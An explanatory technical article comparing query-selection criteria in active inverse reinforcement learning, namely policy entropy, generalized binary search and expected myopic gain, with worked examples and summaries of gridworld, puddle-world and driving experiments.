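# How a robot chooses its questions in active inverse reinforcement learning: policy uncertainty, reward uncertainty and expected value gain compared

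## Learning a reward from a person's choices, and why the robot should pick the questions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function given the behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write a good reward function by hand, and scientists use it to study the motives of animals.

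In active inverse reinforcement learning, the robot picks a situation, asks the person what to do there, and uses the answer to pick the next situation. Answering takes the person time, and a robot that chooses its questions well can learn from fewer answers. Since 2009, researchers have proposed several competing rules for choosing the questions.

### The decision process

Most of this research describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives a small example with five squares in a row. In any square, the robot can step forward or go home. Stepping forward moves it one square to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. Going home always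 returns it to the leftmost square. The leftmost square gives a reward of 0.1, the rightmost gives 1, and the squares between give none. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it is one step away and by 0.81 if it is two steps away.

A policy assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state is the discounted sum of rewards the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Here the optimal policy, which has the highest value in every state, is to always step forward. If a step past either end leaves the robot where it stands, the value of that policy is about 2.14 from the leftmost square and 5.20 from the rightmost.

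The Q-function gives the value of taking an action now and following the optimal policy afterwards. In the leftmost square, going home wastes a turn and has a Q-value of 2.03, against 2.14 for stepping forward, a difference of about 0.11. The same mistake in the rightmost square lowers the value by about 2.27.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Now the rewards are hidden, and the robot watches a person who steps forward in every square. Infinitely many rewards explain this behaviour, including the true one. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As Choi and Kim point out, the set includes constant rewards, which are the same everywhere and make every policy optimal. Researchers call the problem ill-posed because the person's behaviour doesn't determine a single reward.

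Another family of rewards comes from potential shaping, which assigns each state an arbitrary number, its potential. It then adds to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the state the robot enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

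How much ambiguity remains about the reward depends on the person's errors. Someone who never errs reveals which action is best but not by how much. Someone who errs occasionally, and less often when the mistake would be worse, reveals more. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) observe in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such demonstrations contain a ranking of the actions. For one standard model of a noisy expert, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates an older result that behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential.

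Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this leftover ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot acts in the environment where it learned, with the same discount factor. The guarantee no longer holds if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly. Observing agents with different discount factors or transition probabilities would help, since *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that suitable data of this kind determine the reward up to a constant.

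A robot can be very unsure about the reward and still be certain what to do. Lopes and colleagues give the simplest example, a state with only one available action. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give a more practical one in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the robot knows that one action beats another in some state, learning by how much may not improve its policy. They therefore distinguish reward learning, which aims to recover the reward itself, for instance to understand what drives a mouse through a maze, from apprenticeship learning, which aims to find a policy that performs well. A question can help with the first aim without helping with the second.

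### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used a probability distribution over reward functions instead of searching for a single one. The robot starts with a prior, its distribution before it has seen anything. After each observed action, it multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability that a person with that reward would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior over rewards.

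The multiplication needs a model of the person. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks action a in state s with probability

exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and the Q-values are the optimal ones for the candidate reward. The coefficient beta sets how reliable the person is. At zero the person chooses at random, and as beta grows the choices approach the optimal ones.

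Suppose two candidate rewards are left, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In a certain state, action 1's Q-value is 4 higher than action 2's under the first reward and 4 lower under the second. Beta is 1. Only the difference between the Q-values matters, so the expert picks action 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.982, if the first reward is true, and with probability 0.018 if the second is. The robot asks, and the expert picks action 1. Multiplying each reward's probability by the probability of that choice gives 0.6 × 0.982 = 0.589 and 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.007. Dividing the first product by their sum raises the first reward's probability from 0.6 to about 0.988. If the expert had picked action 2, it would have fallen to about 0.027.

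With beta at 0.1, the same answer raises the 0.6 only to about 0.69, because a person that unreliable picks the worse action fairly often. In a state where action 1 is better by 4 under both rewards, the 0.6 stays at 0.6 whatever the expert does, so the robot learns nothing about the reward by asking there.

The model of the person is a simplification, and Skalse and Abate analyze how errors in it affect the inferred reward. If the robot could see the person's complete policy, a wrong beta would only rescale the inferred reward and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A slightly wrong discount factor or transition function could make the inferred reward very inaccurate. When the robot has only a few answers, beta matters too, as the drop from 0.988 to 0.69 shows, yet most work in the area assumes it is known.

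With two candidate rewards, calculating the posterior takes only arithmetic. A realistic task has a continuum of candidates, and in general the posterior can't be calculated exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts from one reward, proposes a neighbouring one, and moves to it or stays depending on the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Over a long run, the rewards it visits approximate the posterior. Each proposal needs its own Q-function, which requires solving a decision process. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when a proposed reward makes another action better.

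Even so, the planning may have to run thousands of times, according to Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their sampler proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them, which takes much less computation. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided that the rewards are small. Lopes and colleagues object that shrinking the rewards to meet this condition changes the likelihood, and that the bound grows exponentially without the condition. An active learner has to repeat the sampling after every answer to update its posterior.

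### The policy the robot would execute

The learned policy is the one the robot would execute if the questions ended now. It is usually the optimal policy for either the mean reward or the most probable reward under the posterior. Researchers judge it by its policy loss, also called regret, which is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the learned policy, both under the person's true reward. The robot cannot compute this loss because it does not know the true reward, but it can compute the loss under each reward sampled from the posterior and obtain a distribution of losses.

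Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises expected loss. A policy and the transition probabilities together determine how often the robot can expect to visit each state, and the policy's value is the sum over states of discounted expected visits times reward. Because value is linear in the reward, a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward, so the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected value. This equality can fail if the robot is also unsure of the transition probabilities, because the expected visits then vary along with the rewards. The argument also applies only to losses that add up across states. The published theorem covers every norm, but a policy that minimises the expected sum of losses may not minimise the expected largest loss.

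The two policies can disagree even in a single decision. Suppose that, in the earlier example, action 1 were better than action 2 by only 1 with probability 0.6 and still worse by 4 with probability 0.4. The policy for the most probable reward would choose action 1, which has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The policy for the mean reward would choose action 2, which has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

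Choi and Kim nevertheless argue for using the most probable reward, with the row of squares as their example. They give the robot the rewards of the three middle squares and let it infer the other two from a demonstration of the optimal action in each square. The policy for the mean reward then sends the robot home from the leftmost square, which contradicts the demonstration. With a uniform prior, it also sends the robot home from the second square. The policy for the most probable reward sends the robot forward from every square, as demonstrated.

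The theorem still holds, because it concerns expected loss under the robot's own posterior. The rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal form a convex set, so the posterior mean would lie in that set if all the posterior's weight did. Some of the weight falls outside because of how the robot models the person. In the leftmost square the true Q-values differ by only 0.11, so a Boltzmann-rational expert with beta = 1 would step forward there only about 53 per cent of the time. Under that model one forward step is very weak evidence, even though the person in the example never errs. Setting beta too low would be enough to produce the failure.

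Choi and Kim also ran larger tests on gridworlds, simulated boards on which a robot moves from cell to cell. When the robot had the correct prior, the most probable reward led to a smaller loss than the mean reward in all four settings where they report both methods. The gap was wide in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and narrow in the others. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward led to a smaller loss in three of the four. Some of the difference may be sampling error, since they had to estimate the mean from Monte Carlo runs. Both kinds of learned policy remain in use.

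### Asking

People do not know where the robot is uncertain, so their demonstrations may not provide the information it lacks. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone showing a robot how to put a vase on the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. Repeating the demonstration with the same layout would not show which of these the person wants, but moving the cup first would. Bajgar and colleagues, in their work on apprenticeship learning, also stress that ordinary recordings may rarely include the risky situations in which a robot most needs to be reliable.

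Active methods share a simple loop:

1. Compute the posterior over rewards from the data so far.
2. Give each possible question a score.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Add the answer to the data and compute the posterior again.
5. Stop, or go back to step 2.

The loop that Lopes and colleagues published has no stopping rule. Bajgar and colleagues stop after a fixed number of demonstrations, and Brown and colleagues stop when an estimate of how much the learned policy could lose falls below a threshold.

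Questions also come in different forms. An action query names a state and asks what the person would do there. It is the easiest kind to analyse, but it can be awkward to answer because the state is shown in isolation. In a critique query, the robot shows a trajectory, a run of states and actions, and the person marks its good and bad segments. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. In a full demonstration, the robot chooses the starting state and the person carries on from there. Bajgar and colleagues think this is more natural for driving, where it is easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated moments.

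The methods differ in their query criterion, the score in step 2. Lopes and colleagues have the robot ask where the policy is most uncertain. Cohn and colleagues (2011) have it ask where the answer is expected to raise the policy's value most, and Cui and Niekum (2018) where the answer is expected to give the most information about the reward.

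## 2009: asking where the policy is most uncertain

Lopes and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to apply active learning to inverse reinforcement learning. The robot starts from a small demonstration, then uses action queries to ask the person what to do in the states where it is least sure of their policy. Later papers call the method Active Sampling.

### From rewards to policies

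An active learner usually asks about whatever it is most unsure of. In inverse reinforcement learning, that is the reward function. The posterior over rewards is a distribution over whole functions and does not distinguish between states, so the robot cannot use it directly to choose where to ask.

Asking about the state whose reward varies most across the posterior is often a poor choice, because the person answers with an action, and the best action depends on rewards in other states too. In the row of five squares, suppose the robot knows every reward except the one in the rightmost square, which is either 1 or 2. Stepping forward is optimal in every square either way, so no answer would change the robot's policy. If the rightmost reward were instead either 1 or 0, the robot would not know what to do in the leftmost square, even though it knows the reward there exactly, because with a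 0 on the right it should go home from every square.

Every candidate reward implies a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. So for any state and action, the posterior over rewards implies a distribution over how probable that action is. Lopes and colleagues have the robot ask about the states where these distributions are most spread out.

"Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the robot still cannot choose between rewards that explain the same policy. Active Sampling addresses only the uncertainty that comes from not yet knowing the policy in some states.

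### The score

The robot computes the score as follows:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Solve the decision process for each one. Write πᵢ(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s under the policy for the i-th reward.
3. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal bins. For each state and action, let μₛₐ(k) be the share of the N rewards for which πᵢ(s, a) falls in bin k.
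4. Compute the entropy of these shares, −Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k).
5. Average the entropies over the actions available in the state:

H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k).

6. Ask in the state where H̄(s) is highest, breaking ties arbitrarily.

The entropy is zero when all the samples fall in one bin and reaches its maximum, log K, when they are spread evenly over all K bins. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits.

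Suppose the robot has sampled ten rewards and has two actions. In one state, action 1 is optimal under six of the rewards and action 2 under the other four. If each sample's policy is the optimal one for its reward, the probability of action 1 is 1 in six samples and 0 in four. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.97 bits. Action 2 has the same entropy, so the state scores 0.97. A state where the samples split nine to one scores 0.47, and one where they all agree scores 0, so the robot asks in the first state.

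Lopes and colleagues introduced the bins because an action's probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and changes with the units. Counting distinct values would not work either. If the policies are stochastic, almost every sampled reward gives a slightly different probability, so nearly every state would get the same score, log N.

Lopes and colleagues do not define the policy that belongs to a sampled reward, and later researchers have read it in two ways. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) takes it to be the optimal policy, which is random only when several actions tie. The probabilities are then 0, 1 or a simple fraction such as 1/2, so the number of bins hardly matters. Bajgar and colleagues take it to be the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose probabilities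 also depend on how much better one action is than another. The bins make more sense on the second reading, but the plots for the first experiment by Lopes and colleagues show the mean and variance of the optimal action, which suggests the first. The two readings are nearly the same for a very reliable person, but they can rank states differently when beta is low.

### The cheaper version

Once the robot has the sampled policies, scoring the states only requires counting, so most of the computation goes into the sampling. In a gridworld with 100 states and one unknown goal, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 samples and had to solve a separate decision process for each.

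The paper's second algorithm first looks for the most probable reward by gradient ascent. It starts from an initial reward, calculates how a small change in each component would affect the likelihood of the person's answers, and steps in the direction that raises that likelihood. This requires the derivative of the optimal Q-function with respect to the reward. A small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the algorithm treats the policy as fixed, which makes the derivative easy to compute. The result is wrong only at rewards where a small change would alter the optimal policy.

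The robot then samples rewards only near the one it has found and scores the states as before. In the 100-state gridworld, this took about 50 gradient steps and 20 samples, which meant solving about 70 decision processes instead of 12,000.

The shortcut can fail when the posterior has several peaks. If the evidence fits a goal in the north-east corner about as well as one in the south-west, the samples may all place the goal near one corner, and the robot will seem certain in states where it should ask. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

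According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Monte Carlo methods can estimate uncertainty about the policy in small tabular domains but do not scale to larger continuous ones. The paper proposes a faster approximation and uses it to choose questions in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. It tests two later criteria there, but not policy entropy.

### The experiments

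The first experiment has 21 states on a line from −1 to 1, and the robot can move left or right. The reward is a quadratic function that peaks at 0.15. The robot knows that the function is quadratic but not where it peaks. A demonstration in the three states at each end shows only that the peak lies between −0.8 and 0.8.

The robot then asked at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which left it certain of the policy. Lopes and colleagues note that this is roughly the bisection method. At any state, the sampled rewards that peak further right favour moving right, and the others favour moving left. The entropy is highest where the samples split evenly, so the robot asks near the median of the possible peaks. Exact bisection would have asked at 0.4 instead of 0.3 but would not have finished sooner. Unless the peak falls exactly on a state, the demonstration leaves 16 possible policies, and no method can always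 tell 16 policies apart with fewer than four left-or-right answers.

The second experiment uses the puddle world, a square in which the robot has to reach a goal while avoiding a puddle. The robot did not know where either was or how large the reward and the penalty were. It asked ten questions per round, and in the run that Lopes and colleagues show, the questions clustered around the goal and the puddle. Both experiments only illustrate the method, since neither includes a comparison with random questions.

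Lopes and colleagues compared Active Sampling with random questions in two sets of gridworlds, running 50 trials in each set with the algorithm that needs less computation. In the first set, one cell of a 15 by 15 grid contains a reward, and the robot has to find out which. Active Sampling reached the same policy error as random questions with about a third as many answers. In the second set, each cell of a 10 by 10 grid has its own unknown reward between 0 and 1. Active Sampling had no apparent advantage there, and Lopes and colleagues conclude that any small benefit would not justify the extra computation.

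### When one answer bears on other states

Lopes and colleagues explain the difference by how much an answer in one state reveals about the others. If the robot asks about a state in the middle column of the 15 by 15 grid, and the person steps east without making a mistake, the goal lies further east. That answer rules out 120 of the 225 cells and changes what the robot should do in much of the grid. Choosing questions helps because some rule out far more cells than others.

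When every cell has its own reward, the rewards can be set to make any policy optimal. If the robot considered all policies equally probable, an answer would settle the action in one cell and leave the other cells as uncertain as before. Every cell where it had not yet asked would have the same score, and it would have to ask in all of them, in any order.

The real case is less extreme, because independent rewards do not make all policies equally probable. If the person steps north, something valuable probably lies to the north, and this is also evidence about the neighbouring cells. The robot has another reason to choose its questions carefully when the person is noisy, since it may need to ask more than once in some states and not at all in others. Bajgar and colleagues later ran 8 by 8 gridworlds with each state's reward drawn independently and beta set to 2. Their own criteria led to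 lower regret than policy entropy did, so the choice of questions mattered there.

The null result of 2009 may also have occurred because the robot used too few samples to rank the cells reliably. It was uncertain about 100 separate numbers but scored the cells with 40 sampled rewards, all from around a single peak.

Prior knowledge can restore the link between states. Lopes and colleagues mention priors under which neighbouring states tend to have the same reward. They expect active questions to help with such priors but to give no significant advantage when the prior treats the states as unrelated.

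### How many questions are enough

Lopes and colleagues gave no bound on the number of questions. Four years later, two of them returned to the problem with a modified method based on a generalisation of binary search.

Ordinary bisection works when the candidates have a natural order, as the peaks of the quadratic do. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied candidates that have no such order. The learner starts with N candidate functions, each of which assigns yes or no to every point, and asks about the point where the remaining candidates split most evenly. Any method needs at least log₂ N answers in the worst case, because no yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates.

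Nowak proves that the learner stays within a constant factor of this minimum under certain conditions. The main condition is that any point can be reached from any other in steps, with the answer changing for only a few candidates at each step. Suppose the answer is yes under most candidates at one point and no under most at another. The majority must flip somewhere along the way, and since only a few candidates change at a time, they must split almost evenly near the flip. The learner can therefore find a good question unless few candidates are left.

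*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) extended the proof to more than two actions. The robot works out the best action in every state for each of a finite list of candidate rewards. It then asks in the state where the most probable best action has the lowest probability, with one exception. If the robot favours different actions in two groups of states, but only one candidate prescribes different actions in them, it may pick one of the two groups at random and ask there.

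If the policies are optimal, this rule usually selects the same state as policy entropy when there are two actions, but it may select a different one when there are four. Suppose the four actions' probabilities of being best are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 in one state, and 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 in another. The 2013 rule picks the first state because its leading action is less likely to be best. Active Sampling picks the second because it gives that state 0.71 bits and the first 0.50.

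If the list contains |H| candidates, Melo and Lopes prove that the probability of still favouring the wrong one after t answers is at most

|H| (1 − λ)ᵗ.

The robot therefore needs at most about (1/λ) ln(|H|/δ) answers to be right with probability 1 − δ. The constant λ depends on how evenly the available questions can split the candidates and on how often the person errs. With two actions, a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, a robot that assumes an error rate of 20 per cent, and the most favourable set of questions, λ is about 0.094. In that case, 99 answers are enough to find the right one of 500 candidates with 95 per cent probability. Doubling the number of candidates adds only seven or eight answers.

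The guarantee holds if each candidate has a single best action in every state, the robot overestimates how often the person errs, and it is possible to move between any two groups of states in steps at which only one candidate changes its action. The last condition fails if the list includes every possible policy. Melo and Lopes observe that the robot then has to ask in every state, as in the extreme case above. This condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives several examples in which Nowak's version of it leads to a very loose bound.

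Melo and Lopes's theorem does not cover their experiments. They gave the robot the person's exact error rate, which makes λ zero. The upper bound on the probability of error is then 500, which rules nothing out. Their test problems also have states with several optimal actions. For such problems they offer a weaker result, about finding at least one optimal action in each state.

In practice the method did much better than the bound suggests. The robot always started with 500 candidate rewards, including the true one. It needed only about 10 answers to find the true reward in a driving task with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze with 900. Melo and Lopes suspect that the maze was harder because many of its candidate rewards led to similar policies. The robot can usually learn a lot about other states from an answer in one state when the list of candidates is this short, however many states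 there are. The problem is harder when the true reward may not be among the candidates.

They compared the method with two other active ones. On small random problems with 10 states, it chose the right action slightly more often than both, but the policy loss was about the same. One of the other methods, by Judah and colleagues (2011), has the candidates vote on the best action and asks where the votes have the highest entropy. That method fell further behind as the number of actions grew. The comparison does not include random questions, so it does not show how much the robot gained by choosing its questions.

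### A counterexample and what remains of it

Bajgar and colleagues argue that policy entropy can lead the robot to ask about states where it already knows the best action. Their example has two states with two actions each, and beta is 2. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability and action 2 gives 1, so action 1 is always better. In the second state, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the robot does not know which action is better, or whether they are equally good.

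The policy entropy is 1.0 bit in the first state and 0.860 in the second, so the robot asks in the first. If the choices have no further consequences, the learned policy cannot lose any value there. In the second state its expected loss is 0.09, and one answer would reduce that to about 0.02.

The figure of 1.0 comes from treating the policy as Boltzmann-rational and counting every distinct probability separately. The expert picks action 1 with probability 0.99966 if the reward is 5 and 0.999994 if it is 7. These two values are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. But the method of Lopes and colleagues sorts the probabilities into bins. With ten bins, both values fall into the top bin, the entropy is 0, and the robot asks in the second state, as it should. Separating the two values would take about 3,000 bins.

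The bins don't help if action 1 is better by either 0.25 or 1, instead of by 4 or 6. The expert then picks it with probability 0.62 or 0.88. These probabilities fall into different bins, so the entropy is 1.0 bit again, and the robot asks about a state where it already knows the best action. If the policies are optimal, as Cohn and colleagues assume, both versions of the first state score 0, because action 1 is always optimal. The table gives all the scores in bits.

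| State | Boltzmann policy, no bins | Boltzmann policy, ten bins | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 better by 4 or 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 better by 0.25 or 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Best action unknown | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The objection therefore holds for Active Sampling with a Boltzmann policy, though not in the example Bajgar and colleagues chose. It also concerns only apprenticeship learning, not reward learning.

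Using optimal policies avoids the problem but discards all information about how large the differences are. A state where the wrong action does almost no harm scores as high as one where it would be catastrophic, and a state the robot will probably never reach scores as high as the one it starts in. Cohn and colleagues raised this objection in 2011.

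## 2011: asking where the answer should raise value most

Policy entropy does not depend on how much reward is at stake in a state or how likely the robot is to reach it. Cohn and colleagues therefore call it only a proxy for what the robot needs, a policy that collects more reward from the robot's current state.

In the earlier example, action 1 is better than action 2 by 4 with probability 0.6 and worse by 4 with probability 0.4. If each candidate reward is paired with its optimal policy, the policy entropy in that state is 0.97 bits. The entropy is the same if the robot has only a 1% chance of ever reaching the state, or if the two actions differ by 1 instead of 4. Cohn and colleagues wanted a score that would fall in both cases, so they scored questions in units of reward.

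### The value of information

The expected value of a piece of information is how much it would improve a decision, averaged over everything it might turn out to be. If no possible finding would change the decision, the value is zero, however uncertain the matter is.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, credit the measure to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard and use it to choose questions about a person's preferences. Their program advises pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how much each outcome matters to the woman. The program starts with a distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women. Each question then asks whether she would prefer a guaranteed outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes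 at stated odds. The program picks the outcome and odds with the highest value of information each time.

They tested the program on 51 utility functions that earlier researchers had collected from pregnant women, using a model with 108 outcomes. Depending on the woman's age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions to reach a fairly loose standard of accuracy and 5.9 to 9.0 to reach a stricter one. So few questions can be enough because, as Boutilier argues in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), a good decision rarely requires full knowledge of someone's preferences.

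The main obstacle is computation. For choice queries, in which a person picks a favourite from a set of products, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under very general assumptions, the best set to recommend is also the most valuable set to ask about. This helps because searching for good recommendations is easier than computing the value of information directly. In an experiment with 506 products, reported in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), the direct calculation took two weeks, and a local search based on the theorem took 0.05 seconds.

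The theorem concerns a free choice among complete options, which for a robot would mean whole policies. An action query resembles a choice query because the person chooses among the available actions, but these are only single steps.

In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), Cohn, Maxim and colleagues applied the value of information to Markov decision processes. Their method was meant for machines such as robotic vehicles, whose operators cannot supervise them all the time. The robot in that paper asks directly for the reward in a state or for the probabilities of an action's results. In 2011 they adapted the method to action queries. These are more natural for a person to answer, but the answers reveal the reward only indirectly, so the robot interprets them using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

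### Expected myopic gain

The robot scores a possible question as follows:

1. For each answer the person might give, compute its probability, averaged over the current posterior.
2. Compute the posterior that would follow from that answer.
3. Find the policy the robot would then adopt.
4. Take the value of this new policy and subtract the value of the present learned policy, both under the updated posterior.
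5. Average these differences over the answers, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.

Write π for the learned policy, R̄ₒ for the mean reward after answer o, and πₒ for the policy that is optimal for R̄ₒ. If V(π, R) is the value of policy π from the robot's current state under reward R, the score of question q is

EMG(q) = Σₒ P(o) [V(πₒ, R̄ₒ) − V(π, R̄ₒ)].

The name is expected myopic gain, or EMG. It is myopic because it treats the question as the last one the robot will ask.

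In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, suppose that the robot is already in the state, its choice has no later consequences, and beta is 1. If action 2 is counted as worth 0, action 1 is worth either 4 or −4. The learned policy picks action 1, which has an expected value of 0.8. With probability 0.596, the person picks action 1, and the robot keeps its policy and gains nothing. With probability 0.404, the person picks action 2. The first reward's probability then falls to 0.027 and the expected value of action 1 falls to −3.79, so the robot gains 3.79 by switching to action 2. The EMG is 0.404 × 3.79, or about 1.53.

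Cohn and colleagues evaluate both the old policy and the new one under the updated posterior. No answer can then have a negative gain, because the new policy is the best one for that posterior. In the example, the robot expected a value of 0.8 before the answer and expects 0 once the person has picked action 2. Comparing those two expectations would record a loss of 0.8, even though the answer saved the robot from a bad mistake.

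A question's score is the same whether it uses the present policy's value before or after the answer. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) shows that the policy's value after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, equals its value before. This term is therefore the same for every question and cannot change their ranking.

Still, the formula uses the learned policy as its baseline. EMG is the amount by which one answer should reduce the expected policy loss of the policy the robot would otherwise execute. In the example, the robot now has a 0.4 probability of losing 4, an expected loss of 1.6, and one answer should reduce that to about 0.07. Policy entropy does not include this loss. Because EMG is in units of reward, the robot can also compare it with the penalty for interrupting the person, and under the 2010 rule it asks only if the gain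 exceeds that penalty. Cohn and colleagues note that Active Sampling offers no clear way to make that comparison.

The table shows what happens to the two scores when the stakes or the chance of reaching the state change, leaving discounting aside.

| Difference between the actions | Chance of reaching the state | Policy entropy (bits) | EMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | certain | 0.97 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.97 | 0.015 |
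| 1 | certain | 0.97 | 0.13 |

Dividing the stakes by four divides EMG by almost twelve. A Boltzmann-rational expert makes more mistakes when less depends on the choice, so its answers become less reliable as well as less important.

### Computing it

In step 3, the robot has to find the policy that does best on average over all the rewards it still considers possible. Ramachandran and Amir showed that planning for the mean reward gives this policy, so the robot only has to plan once.

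To score a question, the robot has to find the best policy for the mean reward it would hold after each possible answer. Cohn and colleagues use a finite list of candidate rewards, so the robot can solve the decision process for each candidate in advance and reuse the Q-values to predict answers and update its posterior. But the mean reward after an answer is a weighted average of the candidates and usually matches none of them, so the robot has to plan again. In a world with 441 states and four actions, scoring every question once takes 1,764 planning runs, while Active Sampling takes none once the robot has solved the candidates.

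The robot must also average the candidate reward functions themselves, because averaging their parameters can give the wrong result. If each candidate has a goal at a different place, averaging the coordinates could put a single goal halfway between them, where no candidate has one. Averaging the reward functions instead gives a map with a weaker goal at each place. Averaging the parameters works when the reward is a linear function of them.

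In the 2010 paper, Cohn and colleagues prove that if the robot may ask only one question before committing permanently to a policy, EMG picks the best question in expectation under the robot's beliefs. A robot that asks several questions, or has time to score only some of the candidates, has no such guarantee. The 2011 experiments test those two cases.

### The puddle world

The first experiment reuses the puddle world of Lopes and colleagues, now on a 21 by 21 grid. The robot always starts in the same cell and moves one cell at a time. Two centres emit reward that fades with distance. Each centre can be a goal (positive reward) or a puddle (negative reward) and can be in any of 25 positions, which gives 2,500 candidate rewards. Cohn and colleagues drew the true reward at random for each trial and simulated a person who always answers with an optimal action. They compared the policy loss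 from the starting cell over five questions chosen by EMG, by Active Sampling or at random.

The comparison was repeated with four discount factors to vary how much distant states matter. A reward 20 steps away keeps 98 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.999, 82 per cent at 0.99, 12 per cent at 0.9 and practically none at 0.2.

After one question, EMG had the lowest loss at all four discount factors, as the theorem predicts. At a discount factor of 0.2, EMG stayed well ahead for all five questions, and Active Sampling did about as well as asking at random. Only the cells near the start matter there, and Active Sampling does not account for the robot's position. At 0.9, which corresponds to the original setting of Lopes and colleagues, EMG was ahead after the second, third and fourth questions.

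With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap narrowed, and Active Sampling had the lower loss after the fourth and fifth questions. Cohn and colleagues had expected something like this, since distant states count almost as much as near ones when the discount factor is close to 1. The result does not contradict the theorem, because each question EMG picks is the best one to ask if no others follow, while the questions Active Sampling picks may work better as a set.

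EMG was ahead again at 0.999, which they did not expect. They found that EMG concentrated its questions around the goal. With so little discounting, the robot collects reward at the goal for so long that passing too close to the puddle on the way hardly matters. Active Sampling did not favor the goal over the puddle.

In his thesis, Cohn explains the whole pattern by how much it matters whether the robot improves its early or later rewards. On this account, EMG weighs the two correctly, which helps most at the extremes and less at 0.99. The explanation fits all four results, but it came after them and rests on a single simulated world. Nobody varied the layout to see whether the reversal moves as the explanation implies.

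### Driving with limited time to think

The second domain is a simulated highway. At each step the robot moves its car left or right or does nothing, while other cars travel at constant, randomly chosen speeds and never change lanes. The reward depends on whether the robot collides with another car, tailgates or trails one, or drives on the shoulder. The robot knows the penalty for driving on the shoulder and has 1,000 candidate settings for the rest of the reward.

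The speeds are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and the robot cannot score every question. It scores a random sample and asks the best one. It also has to approximate the value functions, which sometimes makes the simulated person's answers suboptimal for the true reward. Cohn and colleagues set beta to 40 to allow for occasional mistakes. The robot asks all its questions before it starts to drive, so they averaged the policy loss over possible starting states.

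Their implementation of Active Sampling was about 200 times faster than EMG at scoring a question. When both methods had the same time to choose one question, Active Sampling found the better one if that time was very short. From about three seconds onwards, EMG found the better one, because extra time did not help Active Sampling. In a related test, EMG took about two seconds to score two questions, so at three seconds it was choosing among roughly three random questions and Active Sampling among several hundred. A larger pool helps Active Sampling find a state with higher entropy, but an answer about that state is not necessarily worth more.

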